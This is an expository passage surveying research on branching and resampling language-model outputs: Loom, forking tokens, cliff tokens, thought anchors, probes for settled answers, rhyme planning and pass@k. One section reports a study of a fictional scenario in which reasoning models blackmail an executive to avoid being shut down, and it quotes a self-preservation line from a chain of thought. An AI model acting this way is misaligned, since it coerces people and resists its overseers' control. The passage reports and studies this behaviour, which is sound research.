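A tree with two branches at every token contains more than a million texts after 20 tokens. Much of that branching would be wasted. Reynolds and McDonell point out that at some positions the model gives one token a probability of over 99 per cent, while at others several tokens are plausible.

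Their solution is *adaptive branching*. The program draws distinct tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch with each of them. It doesn't branch where one token has a probability above 99 per cent. If only one position in ten allows a two-way split, 20 tokens produce four texts, compared with about a million if every position split in two.

With a threshold of 0.6, if the program draws "sunny" (0.50) and then "cloudy" (0.20) after "The weather today is", it stops with two branches. If it draws the five words other than "sunny" first, their probabilities add up to only 0.50, so it also adds "sunny" and ends up with six branches. Nucleus sampling also uses a cumulative threshold, but it draws just one token from the set it keeps.

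Adaptive branching creates more branches where the next token is uncertain, but the uncertainty may only be between synonyms. Finding out which branches lead to different endings takes many rollouts from each one. Adaptive branching also requires the token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a closed model that doesn't provide them, such as GPT-6 Astra.

A diagram of the resulting tree can mislead because a branch that starts with "strange" looks the same as one that starts with "sunny", although the "strange" branch is less than a tenth as probable. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of Janus's essays, describes each future as taking up a share of the multiverse proportional to its probability. Many-worlds physics needs a similar rule, since the frequencies that physicists observe match the weights of the branches, not their number.

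### Loom and later branching interfaces

Reynolds and McDonell built their idea into Loom, a writing interface for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Loom shows a story as a tree. At any point the writer can request several continuations, read them and choose which to extend. The writer can also return to an earlier point, edit the text there, or change the generation settings. According to the *Preface*, this was new because other services offered only one continuation at a time.

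There was little evidence that Loom was useful. Reynolds and McDonell tested it with five users, three of whom reported a new creative freedom. Nobody compared them with people writing with GPT-3 without Loom, so the test shows only that some of the first users liked it.

Later tools build the tree in different ways. *generAItor* (2024) displays a model's probable continuations as an interactive tree, which its developers demonstrated with the older models GPT-2 and Bloom. *Narrative Studio* (2025) lets a writer grow a branching story by hand or automatically with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branches, scores them and explores the promising ones further. *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity* (2025) argues that ordinary chat prevents this kind of exploration because it is linear, and tests a visual graph for planning stories instead.

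In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) looked at how people cope without such tools. They interviewed or observed eight heavy chatbot users, and seven struggled to try an alternative without losing context or cluttering the conversation. One described a chat as "a graveyard of half-finished ideas". Others copied everything into a new chat or compared two browser tabs side by side.

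Amin and colleagues then built CanvasConvo, which shows the same conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a branching map, and gave it to 24 people for five days. The participants mostly kept writing in the chat and used the map to navigate and revisit alternatives, though some barely changed their habits. They also had trouble working out which earlier messages a branch still included, and they couldn't merge branches. The study followed people's use of the tool for longer than a short laboratory test could, but it did not measure whether their work improved.

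Some branching tools take the word "multiverse" from statistics, not physics. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher repeats a study's analysis with every defensible combination of choices, such as which outliers to exclude, and reports how the conclusion changes. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to open-ended questions such as "Should we fear death?" The system first asks the user whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else, and each choice leads to further questions and a different answer. A branch in this system is an explicit decision about ideas, whereas a branch in Loom is a different piece of sampled text. The 15 participants said that the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer. However, they did each task with a baseline before using the new system, so part of the benefit may have come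 from working on the same problem twice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The probability of a branch is easier to compute for a language model than for a physical multiverse. Physicists can calculate the chance of each outcome in a small experiment, but nobody can calculate the probability of a world's whole history. Anyone with an open model can compute the probability of any branch from the probabilities of its tokens.

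Shanahan and colleagues use the word *superposition* for a distribution over possible characters. A quantum superposition is more than a distribution, because each path to an outcome has an amplitude, and the amplitudes of two paths can cancel. Text probabilities only add, so the probability of "Hello, world" is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

No one can go back to an earlier moment of the physical world and change it, but the user of a language model can delete the later tokens, edit the rest and run the sampling loop again. The branches of a many-worlds universe are also cut off from one another in practice, while a writer can copy a character or a scene from one branch of a story into another.

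Reynolds and McDonell's users merged branches by hand. Summers-Stay and Voss (2024) automated this in *Generating Converging Narratives for Games with Large Language Models*. Their program runs the model on two different texts, combines the two next-token distributions, and adds the most probable token to both texts. It repeats these steps, so the two texts continue with the same words.

They tried five ways of combining the distributions. One takes the lower of the two probabilities for each token, so a token needs a high probability in both texts to be chosen. When one prompt asked for Japanese companies and the other for car companies, this method produced Toyota, Honda, Nissan and other Japanese carmakers, along with the Korean companies Kia and Hyundai. When one prompt asked for a description of a ragged old sweater and the other for a new racing car, the program produced a single text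 that moved from the sweater to the car. The choice of method mattered less than they had expected. They judged the results themselves and used only one model, with 13 billion parameters, so the results show that merging can work but not how often it does.

*Multiverse* (2025) splits a model's reasoning within a single answer into parallel paths, each of which must make sense without the others, and then merges them in a conclusion that summarises each path's result. Because all the paths contribute to one answer, they are more like parts of a shared task than alternative worlds.

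*A note on semiotic physics*, which describes the analogy as "a prompt, not a theory", adds another difference. In quantum mechanics, a short equation governs an enormous state, whereas a language model's state is only a text and the rule that extends it has billions of parameters.

The rule can also behave in ways that no physical coin does. Kirchner and his co-authors had a model produce a sequence of 0s and 1s, with every other token ruled out. Once the model had produced the same digit four or five times in a row, it repeated that digit with a probability close to one. Unlike a fair coin, whose tosses are independent, a model predicts each token from the earlier ones and tends to continue patterns in them.

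### Would a chess engine be a multiverse generator too?

One objection to the comparison is that "multiverse generator" describes any program that makes a series of random choices. A chess engine scores the possible moves at each turn. A softmax can turn those scores into probabilities, and drawing moves at random from them would produce a branching tree of games. The same is true of poker programs. On this objection, the name seems profound for language models only because people find meaning in stories.

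The best reply is that a base model's probabilities stand for something different from a chess engine's. An engine's score measures how good a move is for the player. The temperature that turns scores into probabilities is arbitrary, since the goal of winning doesn't determine whether the best move should be drawn 60 or 95 per cent of the time. A base model's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, estimate how often a text like the one so far continues in a particular way. In a story about a bad chess player, the most probable next move may be a blunder that an engine trying to win would avoid.

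The branches of a base model are therefore things people might write, including mistakes, lies and magic spells. The difference comes from the training goal and has little to do with language. A chess program trained to predict moves in records of human games would branch in the same sense, because its probabilities would estimate how likely human players are to make each move.

The reply is also weaker for models after post-training. Reinforcement learning makes successful rollouts more probable even if people rarely write such texts, so the probabilities no longer simply estimate how existing text continues. The tree of a model trained to solve problems is therefore closer to the chess engine's. Narrative Studio's search has a similar effect without further training when it spends more effort on the highest-scoring branches.

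## Where do the continuations diverge?

Adaptive branching creates many branches that end the same way. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's". A model can be very uncertain which of the two to use, even though the choice doesn't affect its answer.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a procedure for finding the tokens that affect a model's final answer. It starts from one answer to a question, the *base path*, generated by greedy decoding. At every position in the base path, a program lists the tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to ten. For each of these tokens, it keeps the base path up to that position, adds the token, and has the model write 30 continuations. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

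The *outcome distribution* at a position is the share of continuations that reach each final answer. Each alternative token at that position has its own outcome distribution, and the position's distribution is the average of these, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

o_t = Σ p(w) × o_t,w, where w runs over the alternative tokens at position t

Suppose two tokens are possible at some position, *a* with probability 0.75 and *b* with probability 0.25. After *a*, 27 of 30 continuations end in the answer "yes", and after *b* only 6 of 30 do. Before the model draws a token, the chance of a "yes" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if the model draws *a* and falls to 20 per cent if it draws *b*. Here *a* is a *forking token*, meaning that replacing it with another probable token sharply changes the distribution of outcomes.

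Bigelow and colleagues also describe weighting each continuation by its own probability. The unweighted share of draws is the better estimate, because random draws already produce probable continuations more often. Weighting them as well counts their probability twice and lets a few continuations dominate the result.

The weighted average also limits how much a single token can change the chance of an outcome. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that the chance of a correct final answer, averaged over the possible next steps, equals the chance before the step. Statisticians call such a quantity a martingale. In the example, *a* raises the chance of a "yes" by 17.5 points and *b* lowers it by 52.5 points, and the two changes cancel because *a* is three times as likely. A token with probability p can therefore change the chance of any outcome by at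 most 1 − p. If the model was 99 per cent certain to write a token, writing it changes the chance of any outcome by at most one point. A sharp fork therefore needs substantial uncertainty about the next token, but uncertainty alone isn't enough, as "company" and "company's" show.

### Forks in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Sampling for each base path took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

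In one question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start of the answer, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome at roughly 40 per cent, so a vote among complete rollouts would probably have found it. The outcome distribution stayed stable until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The model then falsely claimed that she had appeared in the film the question asked about.

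The model's confidence, measured at the end of this answer, would be close to 100 per cent. That figure is correct for continuations of this text, but it doesn't show that the model was far less certain 34 tokens after the prompt.

To find such jumps automatically, the researchers measured how far each outcome distribution was from the one at the start of the answer. They then used a statistical model to divide the resulting curve into stretches and estimate where it changed abruptly, at what they call change points.

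| Task | What the model has to do | Questions with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
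| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In CoinFlip, the outcome was usually almost certain from the first token. In LastLetter, it often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer. Some change points fell on tokens that seem trivial. In one GSM8K problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

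Change points show only the forks where the base path took the decisive turn. The last column of the table covers the decisive turns it could have taken but didn't. At each position, Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of the alternative tokens whose outcome distributions were far from that of the base path's token. Their threshold corresponds to moving at least 42 per cent of the continuations from one answer to another. The total is the *hazard*, the chance that a single draw at that position picks one of these tokens.

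*Survival* is the chance of reaching the end without such a draw. It equals the product, over all positions, of one minus the hazard. If the hazard is 2 per cent at each of 100 tokens, survival is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. The paper's printed formula instead subtracts the product of the hazards from one. That would give almost 100 per cent here, so the reported figures can't have come from it.

Low survival means that many small risks add up, even where no single token is dangerous. However, CoinFlip's average survival of only 0.20 is hard to explain if the outcome was nearly certain from the first token, because few later tokens could then have changed it. The survival figures are therefore weaker evidence than the individual cases.

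### How much of the movement is noise?

An outcome distribution estimated from 30 continuations is imprecise. If the true share of an answer is 50 per cent and only one token is probable at that position, the estimate is typically off by 9 points. The estimates at two neighbouring tokens then typically differ by 13 points even if the true share is the same at both. Bigelow and colleagues found about the same number of change points with 10 to 20 samples as with 30, but they drew the smaller sets from the same 30 samples, so the sets shared much of their noise.

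In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They drew 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 on two of those questions, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. For the reasoning model, whose answers are longer, they resampled at every sentence instead of every token.

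With this many samples, most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with a few sharp forks between them. The differences between repeated estimates were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as expected if they come from random sampling. In the 50 per cent example, the typical error falls from 9 points with 30 samples to 3.5 points with 200 and 1.6 points with 1,000.

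Because neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, the researchers could also use fewer samples by pooling them. Their program looks for change points and averages the counts within each stretch between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling helped about as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest forks, where at least 20 per cent of the outcomes changed, pooling was slightly worse than the raw counts. Resampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the forks.

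These results come from small models, short answers and a single multiple-choice test, and the researchers developed their pooling method on only two questions. They also state that an autonomous AI agent, Silico, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The square-root law is standard statistics and should hold for any model, but it is unknown whether forks are equally rare in larger models or in open-ended writing.

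### Forks in mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, the outcome can be reduced to the chance that the final answer is correct. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated this chance along the written reasoning of models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 128 continuations per position and difficult competition problems that the models solved only some of the time. The chance rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of the answers that ended correctly, depending on the model. Sharp rises were common, and the chance also dropped sharply where a model started on an approach that did not work. The 70-billion-parameter model was among the least steady, at 17 per cent, so jumps are not confined to small models.

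Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the individual tokens at which the chance of success drops. They had seven models answer each of 230 problems once, then ran 64 rollouts from every token of every answer, which took 4,047 hours of GPU time. They called a token a *cliff* if the chance of success fell by 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, a total of at least 18 points.

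In one example, a model had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote "2 * 2 * 7" and then a second 7 where the 3 belonged, and the chance of a correct answer collapsed. In another, Qwen3-4B's chance of a correct answer dropped suddenly at two points, or "cliffs", from 69 to 34 per cent and from 44 to 16 per cent. Neither cliff was at the visible arithmetic error. After the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself, the chance rose to 80 per cent. About a third of the answers that contained a cliff still ended correctly.

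To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took wrong answers and drew new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems, 60 per cent of the continuations from before the token succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of those from after it. This is good evidence because the new samples were independent of those used to find the cliffs.

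However, the cliffs that Ko and colleagues call *deterministic*, where the model gave the token a probability above 99 per cent, are doubtful. They make up 9 to 48 per cent of each model's cliffs. A token with probability p can lower the chance of success by at most 1 − p, which is under one point for these tokens, so a measured drop of 18 points is almost certainly noise. The test checks every token of every answer, and if the true chance of success stays at one half, it gives a false alarm roughly once in 300 tokens. When Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid deterministic cliffs, the tokens' probabilities hardly changed, and accuracy rose less than when they trained models to avoid other cliffs.

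The evidence is much stronger for cliffs where the program drew a token other than the most probable one. Such tokens make up 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens in the answers but account for 18 to 62 per cent of the cliffs.

Many forks occur at small symbols. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) locates forks by the model's confidence and finds that 83 per cent of those on one set of competition problems come inside or right after a key reasoning step, often at a variable or an operator. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B solves a problem about a birthday party and writes "There are 4 friends". In one version it continues with a comma and leaves out the host. In the other it continues with "invited" and includes the host. The comma isn't a mistake in itself, but it leads into a sentence that makes the mistake likely. These examples don't establish how often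 punctuation has this effect.

Papers also disagree about where to start new branches. *Fork-Think with Confidence* reports that forking too early often lowers accuracy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) recommends branching early, because accuracy fell sharply when a program cut a model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. The lateness of the cut can't explain this drop. If the beginning and the new ending both come from the same sampling rule, the result is an ordinary rollout, and average accuracy should be the same wherever the program makes the cut. Different sampling settings or an unrepresentative set of answers could explain the drop.

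### Resampling the sentences of a reasoning model

Reasoning models write long texts, known as chains of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences from a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

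For every sentence, they drew 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set they used only the rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. They then measured the difference between the two sets of final answers with the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of each answer's probability without the sentence divided by its probability with it, and averages this over the answers given without the sentence. It is zero if the distributions are the same. If a sentence changes a 50–50 split between two answers into 90–10, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

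Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller ones, probably because an earlier plan had already made them nearly inevitable. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, and its chance of answering correctly fell as it continued. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply.

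Earlier studies measured the importance of a step by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues found that this method missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence and rated calculations as most important. Resampling instead lets the model continue from that step and measures the answers it eventually reaches.

Zhou and colleagues showed that forced answers can differ greatly from the answers a model reaches when it continues reasoning. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. Answers forced right after this sentence were correct only 32 per cent of the time. When the model continued reasoning, 94 per cent of its final answers were correct, almost the same as without the insertion. The difference matters for studies that use forced answers to test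 whether a model has settled on its answer before it finishes reasoning, as Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

### What one chain of thought can explain

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to explain why a model did something. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI system called Alex learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Their chains of thought sometimes include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take as the motive.

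Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Removing a sentence once often doesn't eliminate its idea, because the model may express it again later. They therefore counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and compared the outcomes of rollouts where it did not reappear.

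Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, equivalent to, for example, a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 per cent. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. This suggests that the models' statements about survival did little to cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that self-preservation plays no role, because a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes and they studied only a few scenarios.

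Resampling also shows why editing a chain of thought by hand can mislead. When the researchers inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had produced them at that point, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences didn't fit the surrounding text, and the models often continued as if they weren't there. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the chain of thought has no influence on the decision.

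How often a sentence precedes an outcome is also a poor guide to its effect on that outcome. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job applicants for an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a rejection, but its own effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Sentences that called an applicant overqualified did lower the chance of an interview.

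Some influences act gradually, with no single fork. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue 100 times from the first part of each chain. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept a longer part of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often in the chains with a hint. The hint had made many sentences slightly more favourable to the wrong answer, so a search for one decisive sentence would have failed.

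## Has the model settled the outcome before it writes it?

Resampling a text from a given point shows how often each outcome follows. An outcome is *fixed* at that point if practically every continuation reaches it, and *open* if several outcomes each have a substantial share of the continuations. An outcome can also be *likely and represented*, meaning that most but not all continuations reach it and the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, already carry information about it. Resampling is enough to tell a fixed outcome from an open one, but researchers have to measure or change the activations to find out whether the network represents an outcome.

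### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a person asking a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot never chooses one. It generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects.

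If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This couldn't happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. In Reynolds and McDonell's terms, this is interpretational multiplicity, because the continuations disagree about something that is supposed to be true already.

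Suppose that, given the answers so far, the model has a 50 per cent probability of naming a spoon, 30 per cent a cup and 20 per cent a fork. Two separately generated replies would then name different objects 62 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²). If the probability of a spoon were 95 per cent, they would name the same object at least 90 per cent of the time. Getting different objects therefore shows that the model had not settled on one, but getting the same object twice may only mean that it was very probable.

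The argument doesn't require access to the activations. In a Transformer, the activations for earlier tokens depend only on the text up to those tokens, so when the program regenerates the last reply, they stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences, and only the random draws change. The network can use these activations later, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall them. But if they singled out one object and the model relied on them, every regenerated reply would name that object.

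Shanahan and colleagues add that it is easy to give a chatbot a real secret. The model could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user, or include it in encoded form in the visible conversation. The object would then be part of the text, and regenerated replies could stay consistent with it as long as the software kept that text in the context.

### Asking a model to keep a number in mind

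Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a measurement. They asked a model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that it had done so, they asked whether it was one particular number. They did this in 200 separate conversations for each number. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its shares of "yes" answers should add up to 1 across the ten numbers.

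For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so these models answered "no" to almost every number from 1 to 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how plausible each guess was, and usually answered "no" because any one guess is probably wrong.

Three models had totals within 0.2 of 1, but this doesn't show that they held a number. The text before the question was the same in every conversation, so any number held in the activations would have been the same too, and it should have received nearly all the "yes" answers. Instead, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a total of 1.085, said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 per cent of conversations, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. Its total also changed with the range of numbers. It was 2.18 for 1 to 3, so the model accepted more than two of the three numbers on average, and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

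Most models that ever answered "yes" did so most often for 7, which is also a common choice among people. So 7 may already have been likely before the question came. Huang and colleagues measured only the answers, so their results don't show whether the activations represented 7.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a version of twenty questions with up to 250 comparisons, such as whether its object was heavier than a cat. In 86.5 per cent of games, the model eventually gave contradictory answers that no object on the list fitted. They attribute this to the lack of a fixed object, but their control experiment weakens that explanation. When they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still failed in 72.5 per cent of games. Most of the contradictions therefore don't depend on whether the model had chosen an object.

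The last test was a number trick that asks the model to think of four numbers, then copy, move and remove some of them in a series of steps. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left is the same as one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model passed 26 per cent of the time and most passed less than 6 per cent of the time. Among models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 passed every time and o3-mini 96.7 per cent of the time.

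This matches Shanahan and colleagues' caveat, since a number in the written reasoning is part of the text. But passing doesn't show that a model chose its numbers at the start, because the assistant's replies during the trick were scripted. A model could pick four numbers when the final question arrived and work through all the steps then.

The newest model in these tests dates from April 2025, and later models may answer more consistently. The argument about regenerated replies doesn't depend on a model's age, because a Transformer's activations can't record a random choice that never entered the text.

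### Rhymes that shape the line before them

A model can still carry information about words it hasn't written yet, and predicting the next token often requires it. Suppose the answer to a question is "an elephant" in 60 per cent of continuations and "a whale" in the other 40 per cent. To give "an" and "a" the right probabilities, the network needs information about both animals before it writes either. Both answers are represented at that point, and sampling the article decides between them.

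In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found information of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They replaced parts of the network with components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

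Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable in the middle of the line, because that word sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In another experiment, the researchers injected "green" or "rabbit" at the line break of 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the injected word. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token in the carrot poem.

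These experiments show that the network represented a likely ending and used it to build the line, but not that the ending was fixed, since two candidates were active at once. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They call it *forward planning* when activations at an early token carry information about a later word, and *backward planning* when the model uses this information to choose the words in between. To change a rhyme, they averaged the activations at the end of many lines with the new rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with the old one. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at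 a single token, a method called *steering*.

In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The method also worked on questions with answers such as "an elephant", where it was applied at the question mark and affected both the noun and the article before it.

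Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, but Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model can represent a rhyme without using that representation. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line boundary. They replaced activations to test whether the models relied on this information, and only Gemma-3-27B did.

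The two studies may disagree because they changed different tokens. Many of Maar and colleagues' interventions were on the last word of the first line. This changes the network's information about the sound that the second line has to match, so it could change the rhyme even in a model that looks back only when it reaches the end of the second line. The changes in the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning, because they would not be expected in a model that chose the rhyme only at the end.

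### Answers that a probe can read early

Reasoning models write much more text between the question and the answer, so the outcome has more chances to change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations over the reasoning written so far. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, another language model read the same partial reasoning and judged whether that reasoning had reached an answer.

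On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, long before the written reasoning revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. The model therefore had mostly not settled the harder answers at the start, or at least the probes couldn't detect them.

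For 215 of 522 MMLU answers, DeepSeek-R1's probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. On one of these questions, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability the probe gave option B hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, because it reads like deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer.

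An answer can still change after a probe predicts it with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues report that their probes were well calibrated, so about one in ten predictions made with 90 per cent confidence should be wrong. On one question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that would have suited Python 2. At the thirty-eighth step, the written reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to another answer. A direct test would draw many answers to each question and count how many differ, but Boppana and colleagues point out that this can take too much computation for models of this size.

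Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simpler outcome, whether a model calls a software tool or answers without one. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B and tested them just before the first token of reasoning. Given one prompt that led to a tool call and one that did not, the probes scored the first as more likely to lead to a call more than 90 per cent of the time. Their predictions at this point matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning in over 80 per cent of cases.

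This is good evidence that the decision was likely and represented, but in up to a fifth of cases the probe's reading changed during the reasoning. The prompt alone may also explain part of the probe's success. Some prompts in one of the two test sets offered no tools, so the right decision was obvious before any reasoning.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this changed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A steering vector from an unrelated task changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it treated the volume tool as a play command and set the volume to 100.

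In this example, the model's written reasoning justifies a decision that the researchers imposed. However, they kept steering while the model wrote, so the changed decisions don't show what effect the activations before the first token would have had alone.

### Do the activations represent the alternatives?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined steering with Bigelow and colleagues' method for finding forking tokens, so they could compare the activations of Llama-3.2 3B, a small model, with the actual shares of outcomes. One question asked for the profit or loss on a book sold at 25.75, given that selling it at 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3 per cent profit.

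The model's final answer, a 3 per cent loss, was wrong. Many continuations still reached the correct answer until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114. That word shifted the outcome distribution sharply towards the wrong answer. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before this token and almost never after it, so the outcome was nearly fixed before the model stated its final answer. Across the tokens of this example, steering success correlated moderately (0.57) with the original probability of the correct answer. Zur and colleagues analysed only four examples in this way.

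They also trained a probe to predict the whole outcome distribution at each token from Llama's activations. Over ten questions, the KL divergence between the probe's prediction and the measured distribution averaged 0.11, compared with 0.85 for a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. A second probe, using Gemma-2 2B's activations on the same text, had a divergence of 0.19. Much of the information about possible outcomes is therefore in the text itself, available to any capable model. The lower divergence with Llama's own activations suggests that they contain additional information about Llama's continuations. But Gemma-2 2B is the smaller model, so part of the difference may be because it reads the text less well.

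## What can repeated attempts do that one attempt does not show?

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its rollouts, a single attempt will almost always fail, and the model will seem unable to solve the problem. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the model has about a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal outcomes that the model can produce but that are unlikely to appear in a single rollout.

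### Pass@k and how to estimate it

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p for a real task, so researchers make n attempts and count the successes, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose p is 1 per cent and a researcher estimates pass@100 from 100 attempts. In 37 per cent of such experiments there are no successes, and the estimate is 0. One success gives an estimate of 63 per cent, and more successes raise it to at most 100 per cent. The average estimate over all such experiments is 47 per cent, but the true value is 63 per cent.

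Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an estimate without this bias.

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

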